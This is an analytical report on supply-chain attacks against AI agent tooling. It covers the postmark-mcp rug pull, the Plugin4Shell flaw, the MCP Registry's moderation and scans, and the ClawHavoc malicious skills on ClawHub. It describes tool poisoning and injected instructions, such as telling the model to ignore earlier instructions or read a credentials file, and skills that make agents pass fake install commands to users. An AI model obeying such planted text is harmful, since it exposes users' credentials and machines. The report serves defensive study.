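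Alerting users when a tool's description changes would not have stopped postmark-mcp. Snyk found no notable difference between the last clean version and version 1.0.18 except the blind-copy line, so the text that the model read stayed the same. The method also depends on users reading each alert carefully. Honest developers reword their descriptions too, and a user who has approved many harmless changes may not read the next one closely.

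For a tool on the user's machine, the application can also hash the program's files and check them before each start. That would have detected the new line in the Postmark package. It cannot work for a remote server because the user never has the server's files.

### Pinning a version, and what the pin leaves loose

Many MCP setups don't pin a version. Li and Gao point out that npx, a common command for starting servers, fetches the newest release every time it runs if the settings specify the "latest" version. A user with those settings would have received version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp without doing anything.

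Pinning the package at version 1.0.15 would have protected that user, but at 1.0.16 it would have kept her on the malicious version. The security firm Bishop Fox therefore recommends reviewing a package before adopting it and again each time the pin moves to a newer version. It concludes from the Postmark case that a package with a clean history may not stay clean.

Pinning a tool also does not necessarily fix the versions of its dependencies, the other packages it uses. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports a measurement by James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company. Over five weeks, a server in Corelight's lab ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although it was pinned to one release and nobody changed its settings. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

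The server's settings specified an exact release, but whenever the launcher, uvx, rebuilt the server's environment, it selected versions of the roughly 60 packages the server depended on all over again. The project had a lock file listing the exact version and hash of every dependency, but uvx did not use it. Most starts reused a stored copy of the environment, so the server changed every couple of days rather than at every start.

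The machine's MCP servers made more than 1,600 connections in one week to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall. Zorz does not report that any of the changed packages was malicious, but a malicious dependency would have had the same access.

Attackers do target such packages. In September 2025, they published malicious versions of 18 widely used JavaScript packages, including debug and chalk, to target cryptocurrency wallets. According to Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*, the official MCP software kit for TypeScript depended indirectly on the compromised packages, so developers who had never heard of them could have received the malicious versions. In June 2026, a variant of the self-spreading Shai-Hulud program hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python, and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

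Corelight then looked at 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation method fetches dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or build. The sample was small and not random. Lagermann also said that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one such server, but this is anecdotal, and his company sells security products. Still, the problem is unlikely to be limited to Corelight's lab, because it comes from the ordinary behaviour of a common launcher.

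The remedy worked for Corelight, which installed five servers once from lock files with hashes, turned off update checks and started the servers directly. Over the next two weeks it started them 457 times, and the list of installed packages never changed. OWASP's *MCP04:2025* (2025), guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends watching for the same warning signs, namely changed hashes and new dependencies that install silently.

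### Plugin4Shell: agents that did not check the pin

Even a complete pin protects the user only if the software checks it. Coding agents such as Claude Code can install plugins, which are bundles of skills, commands and connections to MCP servers. A marketplace reviews a plugin and records the hash of the snapshot it reviewed. In September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of Air Security showed that four agents requested the reviewed snapshot but never confirmed that they had received it, a flaw they called Plugin4Shell.

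The agents fetched plugins with Git, which most developers use to track versions of their code. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could give other code a misleading label, so that a request for the reviewed snapshot returned the other code. The agent would then install it and report that everything matched. The affected agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, though Gemini's weakness was in a slightly different step. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent compares the code it actually fetched with the pin and stops if they differ.

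Claude Code and Codex updated plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace approved a new version and moved the pin, the agent fetched the code again, which gave an attacker a chance to swap it on machines where the plugin was already installed. The user did not have to click anything. Air Security stressed that the flaw affected people who had followed the rules:

> "the victim only has to have a plugin installed, from a marketplace they trust"

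The attacker still needed control of the plugin's repository, either as its original publisher or through a takeover. Air Security demonstrated the parts of the chain in separate projects, one on hijacked skills, one on its own plugin, which spread to more than 26,000 agents, and one on the pin, though it said it had proved the whole chain "end to end". Its working attacks on all four agents are good evidence for the flaw itself. Help Net Security quotes the company as saying that customers of its own marketplace and filter were unaffected.

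Air Security found the flaw in May 2026 and told the four companies in June. Two of them released corrected versions of their agents: Anthropic with version 2.1.179 of Claude Code, and OpenAI with version 0.146.0 of Codex. Google decided not to fix Gemini CLI, which it was retiring, and told users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which does not use this kind of pinning. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when the research came out. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its platform does not allow the misleading labels. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, some of which do allow such labels.

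GitHub's reply suggests that a marketplace could protect most users of the three agents that shared the label problem by accepting only plugins stored on GitHub. But this would shut out developers who use Bitbucket or run their own servers, and it would give Microsoft more control over who can publish. A check inside the agent would not shut out any developers.

Some plugins may have had no pinned version to check. A month before the disclosure, Red Hat (2026) warned that Claude Code plugin updates had no version pinning and no hash, so a user who reinstalled a plugin got the developer's latest version. This is hard to reconcile with Air Security's account unless pinning depended on the marketplace, with some recording a hash and others only a link.

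### Signed tool definitions

Hashes and pins reveal that something has changed, but a digital signature can also show who changed it. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signer approved a particular text. In 2025, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed adding signatures to MCP under the name Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI).

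Under ETDI, a tool's provider uses its private key to sign the tool's definition, which includes the description, inputs, version number and required permissions. The host application checks the signature with the public key before offering the tool to the user, and it records which version the user approved. If the version or the permissions change, it asks for approval again. The proposal also lets an identity provider, the kind of company that runs "sign in with" buttons, vouch for the tool's provider and issue signed tokens that list the permissions.

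Signatures would help most against takeovers. A stranger who registers a deleted GitHub account gets the address but not the original developer's private key, so the stranger's version would fail the signature check. A version published with a leaked access token would also fail, unless the developer had stored the signing key where someone with the token could get it.

Signed tool definitions are weaker against a rug pull, because the publisher holds the key and can sign the malicious version properly. A new version number would at least trigger a new request for the user's approval, but the publisher sets that number too. Release 1.0.18 of postmark-mcp still reported itself to host applications as version 1.0.0. With the same number and description, a check on the signed definition alone would have given no reason to ask the user again, because the signature covers the text about the tool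 and not the program behind it.

A signature protects against impersonation only if the host application can check whose key made it. phanpak could have signed the package with a valid key of its own, so the application would have needed a trustworthy record that Postmark's key was a different one. Creating a key is free, so a hobbyist could sign her tools as easily as a large company. Getting the key onto the list that popular host applications accept could be much harder, and whoever kept that list could leave out a competitor.

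### What frozen code misses

Pinning is the most dependable of these defences, but it blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. When Corelight froze one of its servers, 40 of the packages, some of them important for security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every night and updates any affected server the next morning. A large company can pay for that routine, but a person who installs a calendar tool at home is unlikely to follow it.

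A host application could, with less effort, refuse any release less than two weeks old, in the hope that someone else will find any problems by then. Two weeks would have been long enough for postmark-mcp, which was gone from npm eight days after the malicious version appeared, though seven days would have been slightly too short. The delay helps only if someone examines new releases in the meantime, as Koi did in its monitoring. It also leaves users exposed for two more weeks when a release fixes a flaw that attackers already know about.

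Docker reviews the MCP servers in its catalogue itself. It pins each server to an exact snapshot and reviews every proposed update separately. Claude Code and Codex look for risky changes, then a person makes the final decision. This keeps the pins current without admitting unreviewed changes, but the catalogue's users can't receive a developer's urgent fix until Docker approves it.

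## The official MCP Registry: identity checks without security review

The MCP Registry, the MCP project's own list of servers, accepts servers without review, unlike Docker's catalogue. A developer only has to prove control of a GitHub account or a web domain. The project launched the registry as a preview on 8 September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *Same Name, Different Server* (Obada Kraishan, Texas Tech University, 2026) counted 21,643 servers on it in August 2026.

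### A list of names and addresses

The registry stores a short file about each server rather than the server's code. The file gives the server's name, a description, where to get it and the settings needed to start it. The location might be a package on npm or, for a remote server, a web address. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, developers can list closed-source servers as well as open ones, as long as the public can install or reach them.

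A server's name must begin with the account or domain its publisher controls. Someone with the GitHub account `ana` can publish servers under `io.github.ana/`. The owner of example.com can publish servers under `com.example/` after passing a test that requires access to the domain's settings or website.

This check would have made the fake Postmark package easier to spot. Its publisher, phanpak, could have listed it under the phanpak account but not under Postmark's domain. A user would still have had to notice the difference, and SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* points out that publishers can choose names that closely resemble well-known ones.

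The maintainers leave security scanning to package registries such as npm, which store the code, and to sub-registries, which are marketplaces and other lists that copy entries from the official registry. Both have gaps. The malicious Postmark package stayed on npm until its own developer deleted it. A remote server may have no package for npm to scan, and 35.9% of the version records in Kraishan's count declare a remote address. Even when the developer publishes a remote server's source code, the server may run different code, as Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of OX Security notes in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026).

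The maintainers expect sub-registries to copy new entries regularly, perhaps hourly, and they want host applications to use sub-registries instead of the official registry. GitHub and Anthropic each run one. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* explains that a sub-registry can select servers, include a company's internal ones, and add ratings, usage figures or security audits. A sub-registry doesn't have to do any of this, so users have to find out what each one checks.

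Bustan writes that his team studied five marketplaces and found no review in any of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* names only three: the official registry, GitHub's, and the marketplace for the coding agent Cline. Docker reviews its catalogue, and OpenAI and Anthropic review the directories for ChatGPT and Claude, so Bustan's broader claim that MCP marketplaces have no equivalent to an app store's malware scanner is overstated. OX Security sells security software, so it benefits if companies believe nobody else checks these tools.

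### What the maintainers remove and what they keep

The moderation policy, published by Model Context Protocol, warns users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove four kinds of entry:

- illegal content, which under the policy includes copyright violations and hacking tools
- malware, whatever the publisher's intentions
- spam, such as the same server submitted under many names
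- servers that do not work

They deliberately keep servers that are buggy, low-quality or duplicates of others, as well as servers with adult content or security vulnerabilities. Unlike the developer of malware, the developer of a vulnerable server may be honest, but an attacker could still exploit the flaw.

The spam rule covers only some of the wording that publishers use to get models to choose their servers. A description stuffed with marketing copy counts as spam if the server does something unrelated, but the publisher of a working weather server may praise it as much as they like within the character limit.

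Anyone can report a server by opening an issue on GitHub, and a developer can appeal a removal the same way. When the maintainers remove a server, they normally mark its entry as deleted but keep its information available, so that sub-registries can see the change and drop the server too. The policy does not require sub-registries to do so, and installed copies keep working, as they did with the Postmark package.

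The maintainers explained this openness when they launched the registry. Companies and volunteers had already built their own lists, and the maintainers did not want to displace them. They also argued that users have different needs. A marketplace for one host application can be selective for its users, and a company with strict rules can run a private list, while both draw on the same source in the same format. Limited capacity is another reason, since the policy describes a community project that can do little moderation.

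This case is strongest for duplicates. If the maintainers refused a second weather server because one was already listed, they would be deciding the competition between the two. The case is weaker for vulnerable servers, because the maintainers could attach a warning to a server without removing it. They leave such warnings to the sub-registries.

### Who runs the registry and MCP

A working group of volunteers and company employees runs the registry. Its charter, dated 8 April 2026, names two leads, Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP and Radoslav Dimitrov of Stacklok, and two other members. By then, Adam Jones of Anthropic and Toby Padilla of GitHub, who helped launch the registry, had moved to emeritus status.

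The group decides technical questions by consensus, but it needs approval from MCP's Core Maintainers, who have the final say over the protocol, to change the specification or widen its own remit. The charter explicitly excludes ranking servers or choosing between them for users. One of the group's leads works for PulseMCP, which runs its own list of MCP servers and could gain if the registry favoured some entries. Because the registry doesn't rank servers and has very few grounds for removing them, he has little power to misuse.

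In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Block and OpenAI contributed projects at the same time (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board controls the budget, member recruitment and the admission of new projects, but each project keeps full control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The same maintainers stayed in charge of MCP.

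The Agentic AI Foundation appointed David Nalley of Amazon Web Services as chair of the board in February 2026, and by 22 October it had 305 member organizations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Many of them compete, which makes it harder for one company to shape the protocol to suit itself. But the board does not decide which servers appear in the registry or which ones a popular host application shows its users. A developer can publish in the official registry without anyone's approval and still reach hardly anyone if the big sub-registries leave the server out.

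### What a scan of 14,353 servers found

Kraishan scanned the source code of servers in the registry to estimate how common eight kinds of weakness are. Of the 21,643 servers, 17,190 had a usable link to source code on GitHub. After dropping dead links and empty projects, he had code for 14,353 servers, about two-thirds of the total. His scanner used 31 text patterns, each designed to find one kind of weakness. He did not run or contact any server, so his results show risky code, not successful attacks.

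Text patterns produce false alarms, so Kraishan checked a sample of his scanner's results by hand. Of 294 findings, 42 for each of seven weaknesses, 165 (56%) were correct. He also inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two contained a real problem.

He used these results to correct the raw figures. If the scanner flags a share *k*/*n* of servers, and a fraction *p* of the checked findings are correct, the corrected share is

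corrected share = (*k*/*n*) × *p*

The scanner flagged 1,373 of 14,353 servers (9.57%) as left open to the network. Of the 42 such findings in the sample, 30 (71%) were correct, so the corrected share is 6.83%.

| Weakness | Flagged | Correct in sample | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper access checks | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
| Dependencies with no version limit | 2.96% | 39 of 42 | 2.75% |
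| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 30 of 42 | 0.95% |
| Passes the caller's credentials to another service | 0.68% | 33 of 42 | 0.54% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 0.69% | 16 of 42 | 0.26% |
| Wider permissions than the task needs | 0.88% | 10 of 42 | 0.21% |
| Lets an attacker insert commands | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |
| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | 0% | none to check | n/a |

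The scanner reported at least one high-severity weakness in 11.14% of servers, and Kraishan's corrected estimate is about 7.6%. He did all the labelling himself, so it's unknown whether a second person would have agreed. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add problems the scanner missed, so the corrected figures are closer to a minimum.

Nearly all of the 7.6% comes from the first row, which covers servers that accept connections from any network, allow any website to call them, or have authentication switched off. Kraishan traces these settings to the templates and software kits that developers start from, where they are the easiest option. He recommends safer defaults, which would protect many users without requiring anyone to approve a server.

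The security company Reco got a higher figure from a much smaller sample. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* reports that just over a quarter of the 500 MCP servers Reco analysed offer a network connection, and that half of those have no authentication. That is about one server in eight.

The false alarms lend some support to the maintainers' decision to keep vulnerable servers. If they had deleted every server that Kraishan's scanner flagged for letting an attacker insert commands, about five out of six deletions would have been mistakes, judging by his sample, and each would have left an honest developer to appeal. A more careful scanner would make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to check its findings by hand, and the working group has four listed members.

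### Why stars are a poor guide

Users who can't read code often judge a project by its GitHub stars, which people give to projects they like or want to find again. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and the number of weaknesses his scanner reported. When he sorted the servers into ten groups by popularity, the second-least popular group had the highest rate of high-severity findings, at 18.6%. The most popular group had the lowest, at 7.5%, but the rates in between fell and then rose again.

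Part of the explanation is that popular servers tend to have more code, which gives developers more chances to make mistakes and scanners more chances to find them. After Kraishan adjusted for code size and project age, a server with 1,000 stars had about a fifth of the odds of a high-severity finding that a similar server with no stars had. But the servers users see also differ in code size and age. Stars, code size, age and the other features he tested together explained very little of the variation between servers.

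Most servers in the registry also have too few stars for the count to help users much. The median server has one star, and 7,156 have none.

### Entries that change under the same name

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. In 51.1% of them, the description, packages or remote address had changed. In 40.6%, at least one change was what he calls silent, meaning the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different host.

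The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds because most of those servers had only rewritten their registry description, a blurb of at most 100 characters for people browsing the list. The model instead reads the tool descriptions that the server supplies. The percentages also leave out servers with only one version. Of all 21,643 servers, about 17% made a silent change and 1.7% moved to another host.

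The more serious problem is that none of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool description, because the format has no place for one. If someone adds an instruction to steal private keys to a server's tool description, the server's registry entry can stay the same.

Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that developers with careless habits tend to produce both, though he does not claim that one causes the other. If he is right about the habits, frequent changes could be an easily checked warning sign for anyone who cannot see the code.

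### Why a migration looks like a takeover

Most of the 370 moves were probably routine, as Kraishan says. If the developer of the weather server switches hosts, she logs in with her GitHub account and publishes a new version with the new address. A thief who steals her GitHub credentials can log in as her and publish a version with an address he controls. In both cases the registry receives a valid login, a new version number and a new address. The record would also look the same if she sold the project.

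If the host application saved the server's address when the user installed it, it keeps calling the old address. If it looks the name up again, it calls the new address, and MCP does not require it to notify the user of the change.

A signature made with a separate key would help here, but Kraishan proposes something simpler. The registry would treat a move to a new host as a major change, and the application would ask the user to approve the server again. The registry would also store tool descriptions with each version, so that an application could show what had changed. Users would still have to judge whether a move was genuine, but they would seldom need to, since Kraishan counted only 441 moves in the registry's first eleven months.

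An attacker could take over some servers without changing their registry entries. OX Security examined 15,465 entries, which pointed to 5,095 different hosts, and found that 2.3% of the host names no longer worked. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from every agent still set up to call the old server. If the server's registry name used the same domain, the buyer could probably also publish new versions under that name, because the registry checks only who controls the domain now. Bustan does not report that anyone has done this.

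### How long a check of an entry stays current

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), Gautam Bharti compares 120 copies of the registry to find out how soon a review of an entry goes out of date. Bharti tracked the registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, while it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966.

On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed. If a different set of servers changed each day, purely at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

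1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 36%

The measured share was only 11.9% because the same servers change repeatedly, while the formula assumes that changes are spread evenly. About three-quarters of the servers never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Only 3.3% of descriptions changed in 30 days.

Kraishan found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed, which is 21% of all servers in the registry. That share is close to Bharti's quarter, although the two studies cover different periods and count slightly different things.

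Bharti found that rechecking only the servers that change most works badly. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught about 10% of those whose descriptions changed in the following period. About half of the changes were in servers too new to have a history, and most of the rest were in servers that had never changed their description before. He recommends storing a hash of each description and rechecking the description whenever its hash changes, with an occasional check of the whole registry. In the last 30 days of the study, that would have meant rechecking about 39 descriptions a day, which an automated check could handle.

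Bharti runs a scanner that publishes verdicts on registry entries, so he has an interest in showing that entries need regular rechecking. But his main measurement makes the problem look smaller than the usual calculation does. He released the data and corrected five claims from his first version, including an estimate of the daily workload that was about half the true figure. His study does not cover the tool descriptions that models read, which could change much faster or much more slowly.

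### No poisoned descriptions, or 22%

Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that OX Security had found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged. The security company Island found signs of manipulation in about 3.3% of the server builds it scanned.

| Study | Result | Share of what | What counted |
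|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 0% | Servers with source code on GitHub | Known kinds of hidden instruction in tool descriptions |
| Island | 3.3% | All server builds scanned | Injection phrases, and output that could deceive the model or the user |
| OX Security | 22% | Servers already flagged as suspicious | Prompt injection or tool poisoning |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from different denominators. OX Security examined 542,207 software components, including npm packages, PyPI packages, skills and MCP servers, but the 22% applies only to the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious. If it had flagged one server in 100, 22% of those would be 0.22% of all servers. Infosecurity Magazine does not give the number of servers flagged, so readers can't calculate the overall rate from its article.

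The detectors also looked for different things. Kraishan's scanner had four patterns for tool poisoning, based on published attacks. They covered text telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, hide something from the user or read a credentials file first, as well as the emphatic tags Invariant Labs used in its demonstration. The scanner would have missed malicious instructions worded differently. Because it flagged nothing, Kraishan could not test how accurate the patterns were.

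Kraishan's finding of no overt poisoning also covers only the 4,238 of 13,051 projects where the scanner found tool descriptions in the source code to check. He calculates that the true rate is unlikely to exceed 0.027% of the servers scanned. The same calculation with only those 4,238 projects gives a ceiling of about 0.09%, which is still low.

According to SecurityBrief US, Island's broader study covered 33,563 server builds and 475,865 tools, and Island did not present its findings as confirmed vulnerabilities. The study also looked for signs that Kraishan did not, such as hidden text in a tool's output that makes a user's screen show something different from what the model received. Such output appeared in 0.8% of servers.

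Some of the remaining difference may come from where the servers run. OX Security reported that 67% of the MCP servers ran on computers controlled by their publishers, so outsiders could not verify the code. Kraishan could scan a remote server only if its developer had published source code, and a developer who intends to steal data has good reason not to publish the code that does it. He also had to assume that the published code matched the running server.

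Judging by the three studies, openly poisoned descriptions are probably rare among the registry's open-source servers, but the rate among closed and remote servers is unknown. The 22% figure describes what suspicious servers do, not how common they are, so it does not belong in the earlier formula for the chance that at least one of a user's tools is hostile.

OX Security's report found that 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious in the first version it observed. OX Security collected its data between July and October 2026, so some of these servers may have had clean versions before that. For the rest, pinning and change alerts would not have protected the user, and only a check before the first use could have.

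## ClawHub: an open marketplace and its malware

ClawHub is the public marketplace for skills that extend the agent OpenClaw. In early 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of skills that were malicious from the start. OpenClaw is free, open-source software that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and had renamed it twice by the end of January. Its GitHub project soon had more than 160,000 stars, according to the *Technical Advisory* from the antivirus company Bitdefender.

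### What a developer needed in January 2026

To publish on ClawHub, a developer needed a GitHub account at least one week old and a SKILL.md file containing instructions for the agent. The Hacker News reported that the account's age was the only restriction. ClawHub did not verify anyone's identity, and nobody reviewed a skill's security before it went live.

The skill could then do whatever the OpenClaw agent could do, such as run commands, change files and send data over the internet. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, warned that an attack could reach essentially the whole machine unless the user had confined the agent.

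This openness made it very easy for users to add new abilities to their agents. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "install skill vetter", which the agent turns into a request to ClawHub. If the agent is unsure which skill the user means, it searches the marketplace and takes the top result. The paper also notes that other agents, including ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, can install skills from ClawHub.

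Developers could reach those users without anyone's permission. They published skills that control a Roku television, copy meeting notes to local files, or fetch data from a health tracker. Even obscure skills were downloaded. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found a median of 515 downloads per skill in June, and the less popular half of the listings accounted for nearly 19% of all downloads. Download counts are easy to fake, though. Before the main attack became public, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill with a demonstration backdoor and inflated its download count, which led many people to install it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*.

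ClawHub grew nearly twelvefold in seven weeks, from 2,857 skills when Koi audited it around the start of February to 33,399 by 20 March.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The malicious skills began to appear in late January. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that more than 230 were discovered between 27 January and 1 February. Oren Yomtov of Koi then had his own OpenClaw agent, Alex, examine every skill on the marketplace, and he checked its findings himself. Koi (2026) reported 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used nearly identical tactics and seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

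A typical ClawHavoc skill was presented as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube video summarizer, with professional-looking documentation. Under "Prerequisites", the attacker claimed that users had to install another program first. Windows users had to download a password-protected ZIP file, whose contents antivirus scanners could not inspect. Mac users had to copy a command from a web page and paste it into Terminal, the Mac app for running typed commands.

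The Mac command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, login keys and data from more than 60 cryptocurrency wallets. Koi counted 111 skills disguised as cryptocurrency tools. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it.

Two of the six other malicious skills did search Polymarket, a prediction market, but their code also hid a command that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the search ran. A third, presented as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw kept its credentials and sent the contents to an outside address. The other three used a fake login program.

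A few accounts published most of the malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a source that attributes 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. Bitdefender identified 14 accounts that published malicious skills. One of them uploaded a new one every few minutes, probably with a script. Another dated from 2016 and had published both clean and malicious skills, which Bitdefender considers typical of a hijacked account.

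Removing a skill delayed these publishers only briefly. On 2 February, Snyk found a malicious skill called "clawhub", with 7,743 downloads. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, and the attacker returned later that day with "clawdhub1", according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*. The new version had nearly 100 installations by the time Snyk published its warning. These figures are not counts of victims, because users still had to follow the false installation steps and attackers inflated some download numbers.

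### Why deceiving the person was enough

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines one of these skills, called "yahoofinance". It had no financial functions, and its only purpose was to get the agent to pass the false installation instructions on to the user.

This attack could work without the model disobeying anyone. Many legitimate skills need another program, and an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so repeating a setup step is normal behaviour. The harmful program was on another website, and the text in the model's context looked like an ordinary setup note.

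The user then ran the command herself, with her own permissions. The agent had made no tool call for her to confirm, and a sandbox around the agent would not have confined a program she started outside it. Paul McCarty, who investigated the campaign for the research site OpenSourceMalware, said it required "no technical exploits". He compared it to ClickFix, a trick in which a web page shows a false error and instructions to fix it by pasting in a command. On ClawHub, the instructions came from the user's own assistant, which she had more reason to trust than an unfamiliar web page.

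A more cautious model might still have warned her that it was odd for a wallet tracker to need a stranger's password-protected file. The model matters more when the agent has permission to run commands, because the agent can then carry out the fake setup step without the user.

### Why the counts differ

Researchers' counts from early 2026 range from 49 malicious skills to 1,184, partly because the marketplace was changing quickly. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7%. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first week of February, when attackers were uploading fastest, were malicious. Another Bitdefender scan found almost 900 malicious skills, nearly 20% of the total.

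The highest count of malicious skills, 1,184, comes from *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. The count is cumulative and includes skills ClawHub had already removed. Dividing it by the 3,498 skills that Antiy reports remained after the removals would therefore wrongly suggest that a third of the marketplace was malicious.

The two low counts, both 1.9%, come from different samples. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, some of which came from a second marketplace, skills.sh. *ClawdPwned*, an audit for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. Removing exactly the 341 skills on Koi's list would have left ClawHub with 2,516, close to the size of the *ClawdPwned* sample. The audit may therefore have missed most of the campaign because ClawHub had already removed those skills,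 although its examples include a few that use the same tricks.

The studies also disagree about what "malicious" means. The *ClawdPwned* list includes a skill that rigs votes on Reddit through multiple accounts, which harms Reddit rather than the person who installs it. Snyk (2026) reported 1,467 malicious payloads in the headline of a post, but that was the number of skills with a security flaw of any severity, which could include skills whose developers were only careless.

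| Source | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | about 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender | first week of February | not stated | not stated | about 17% |
| *Technical Report* | early February | 3,984, two marketplaces | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | not stated | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| Koi, update | 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
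| Antiy | February | running total | at least 1,184 | n/a |

Koi's figure is probably the most useful for a user in the first days of February, because it covers the whole marketplace at a known time. Someone who installed five skills at random would have had a 47% chance of getting at least one that was malicious. Real users don't choose at random, and those looking for cryptocurrency tools faced a higher risk. Koi, like Snyk and Bitdefender, sells protection against malicious skills, but McCarty's separate count of 386 is close to Koi's.

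All these percentages depend heavily on how often one attacker copies the same skill. Another 300 copies would sharply raise the malicious share, though there would still be only one attacker to stop.

### What the operators did

The OpenClaw team did little at first. McCarty contacted the team several times, and he reported that Steinberger said he was too busy to address the problem.

Steinberger then let signed-in users report skills. Each user could have up to 20 active reports, and ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three different users had reported it. The operators also removed many malicious skills in early February, but at least eight of those Snyk had confirmed as malicious were still available when it published its report.

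*OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by 9 February ClawHub was scanning skills with VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw, when a developer publishes a skill, ClawHub packages its files and calculates a hash. If VirusTotal has not analysed that exact package before, ClawHub uploads it, and a language model examines what the instructions and code do. ClawHub approves skills that the model finds benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones but still lets users download them, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily.

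OpenClaw acknowledged that the scans would miss some attacks and wrongly flag some legitimate skills. Developers of wrongly flagged skills could write to its security team. OpenClaw hired O'Reilly, who had demonstrated the inflated download count, as its lead security adviser.

ClawHub later added its own review, ClawScan, in which a language model weighs the scanners' results and information about the skill and its publisher. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), by members of the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA, reports ClawScan's verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May. ClawScan rated 206 of them malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 suspicious (37.8%). The paper warns against treating these figures as measures of how common malicious skills are, because the verdicts are automatic. The 206 include a browser tool that openly advertised ways past websites' checks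 for bots, so ClawScan's definition of "malicious" also covers harm to third parties.

On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills and document what each one does. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written Chinese news brief, reports that the company Manifold Security found 23 plugins, out of 1,508, with misleading names that began with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/" even though the plugins came from outsiders. There was no evidence of malicious code in them. According to the brief, ClawHub restricted the use of such names on 17 June, removed all 23 plugins within two days, and gave brand owners a way to claim their names.

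### What Unit 42 still found

In late June, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described five malicious skills that had got onto ClawHub between February and May. Two of them, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for financial traders. They used the same kind of false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with a new server and a different password-stealing program. ClawHub's automatic audit passed one and returned no verdict on the other, more than three months after Koi had described the trick in detail.

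A third skill, omnicogg, put its malicious command at the start of a file and followed it with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog exposed it in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. It may have stayed up because VirusTotal's result was clean, though a person who had read JFrog's warning could have removed it.

The other two skills made money through the agent's ordinary behaviour. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers. Each time a user asked a question, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, with instructions to use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the skill on ClawHub. Comparison websites often use referral links too, but here the user thought the advice came from her own assistant.

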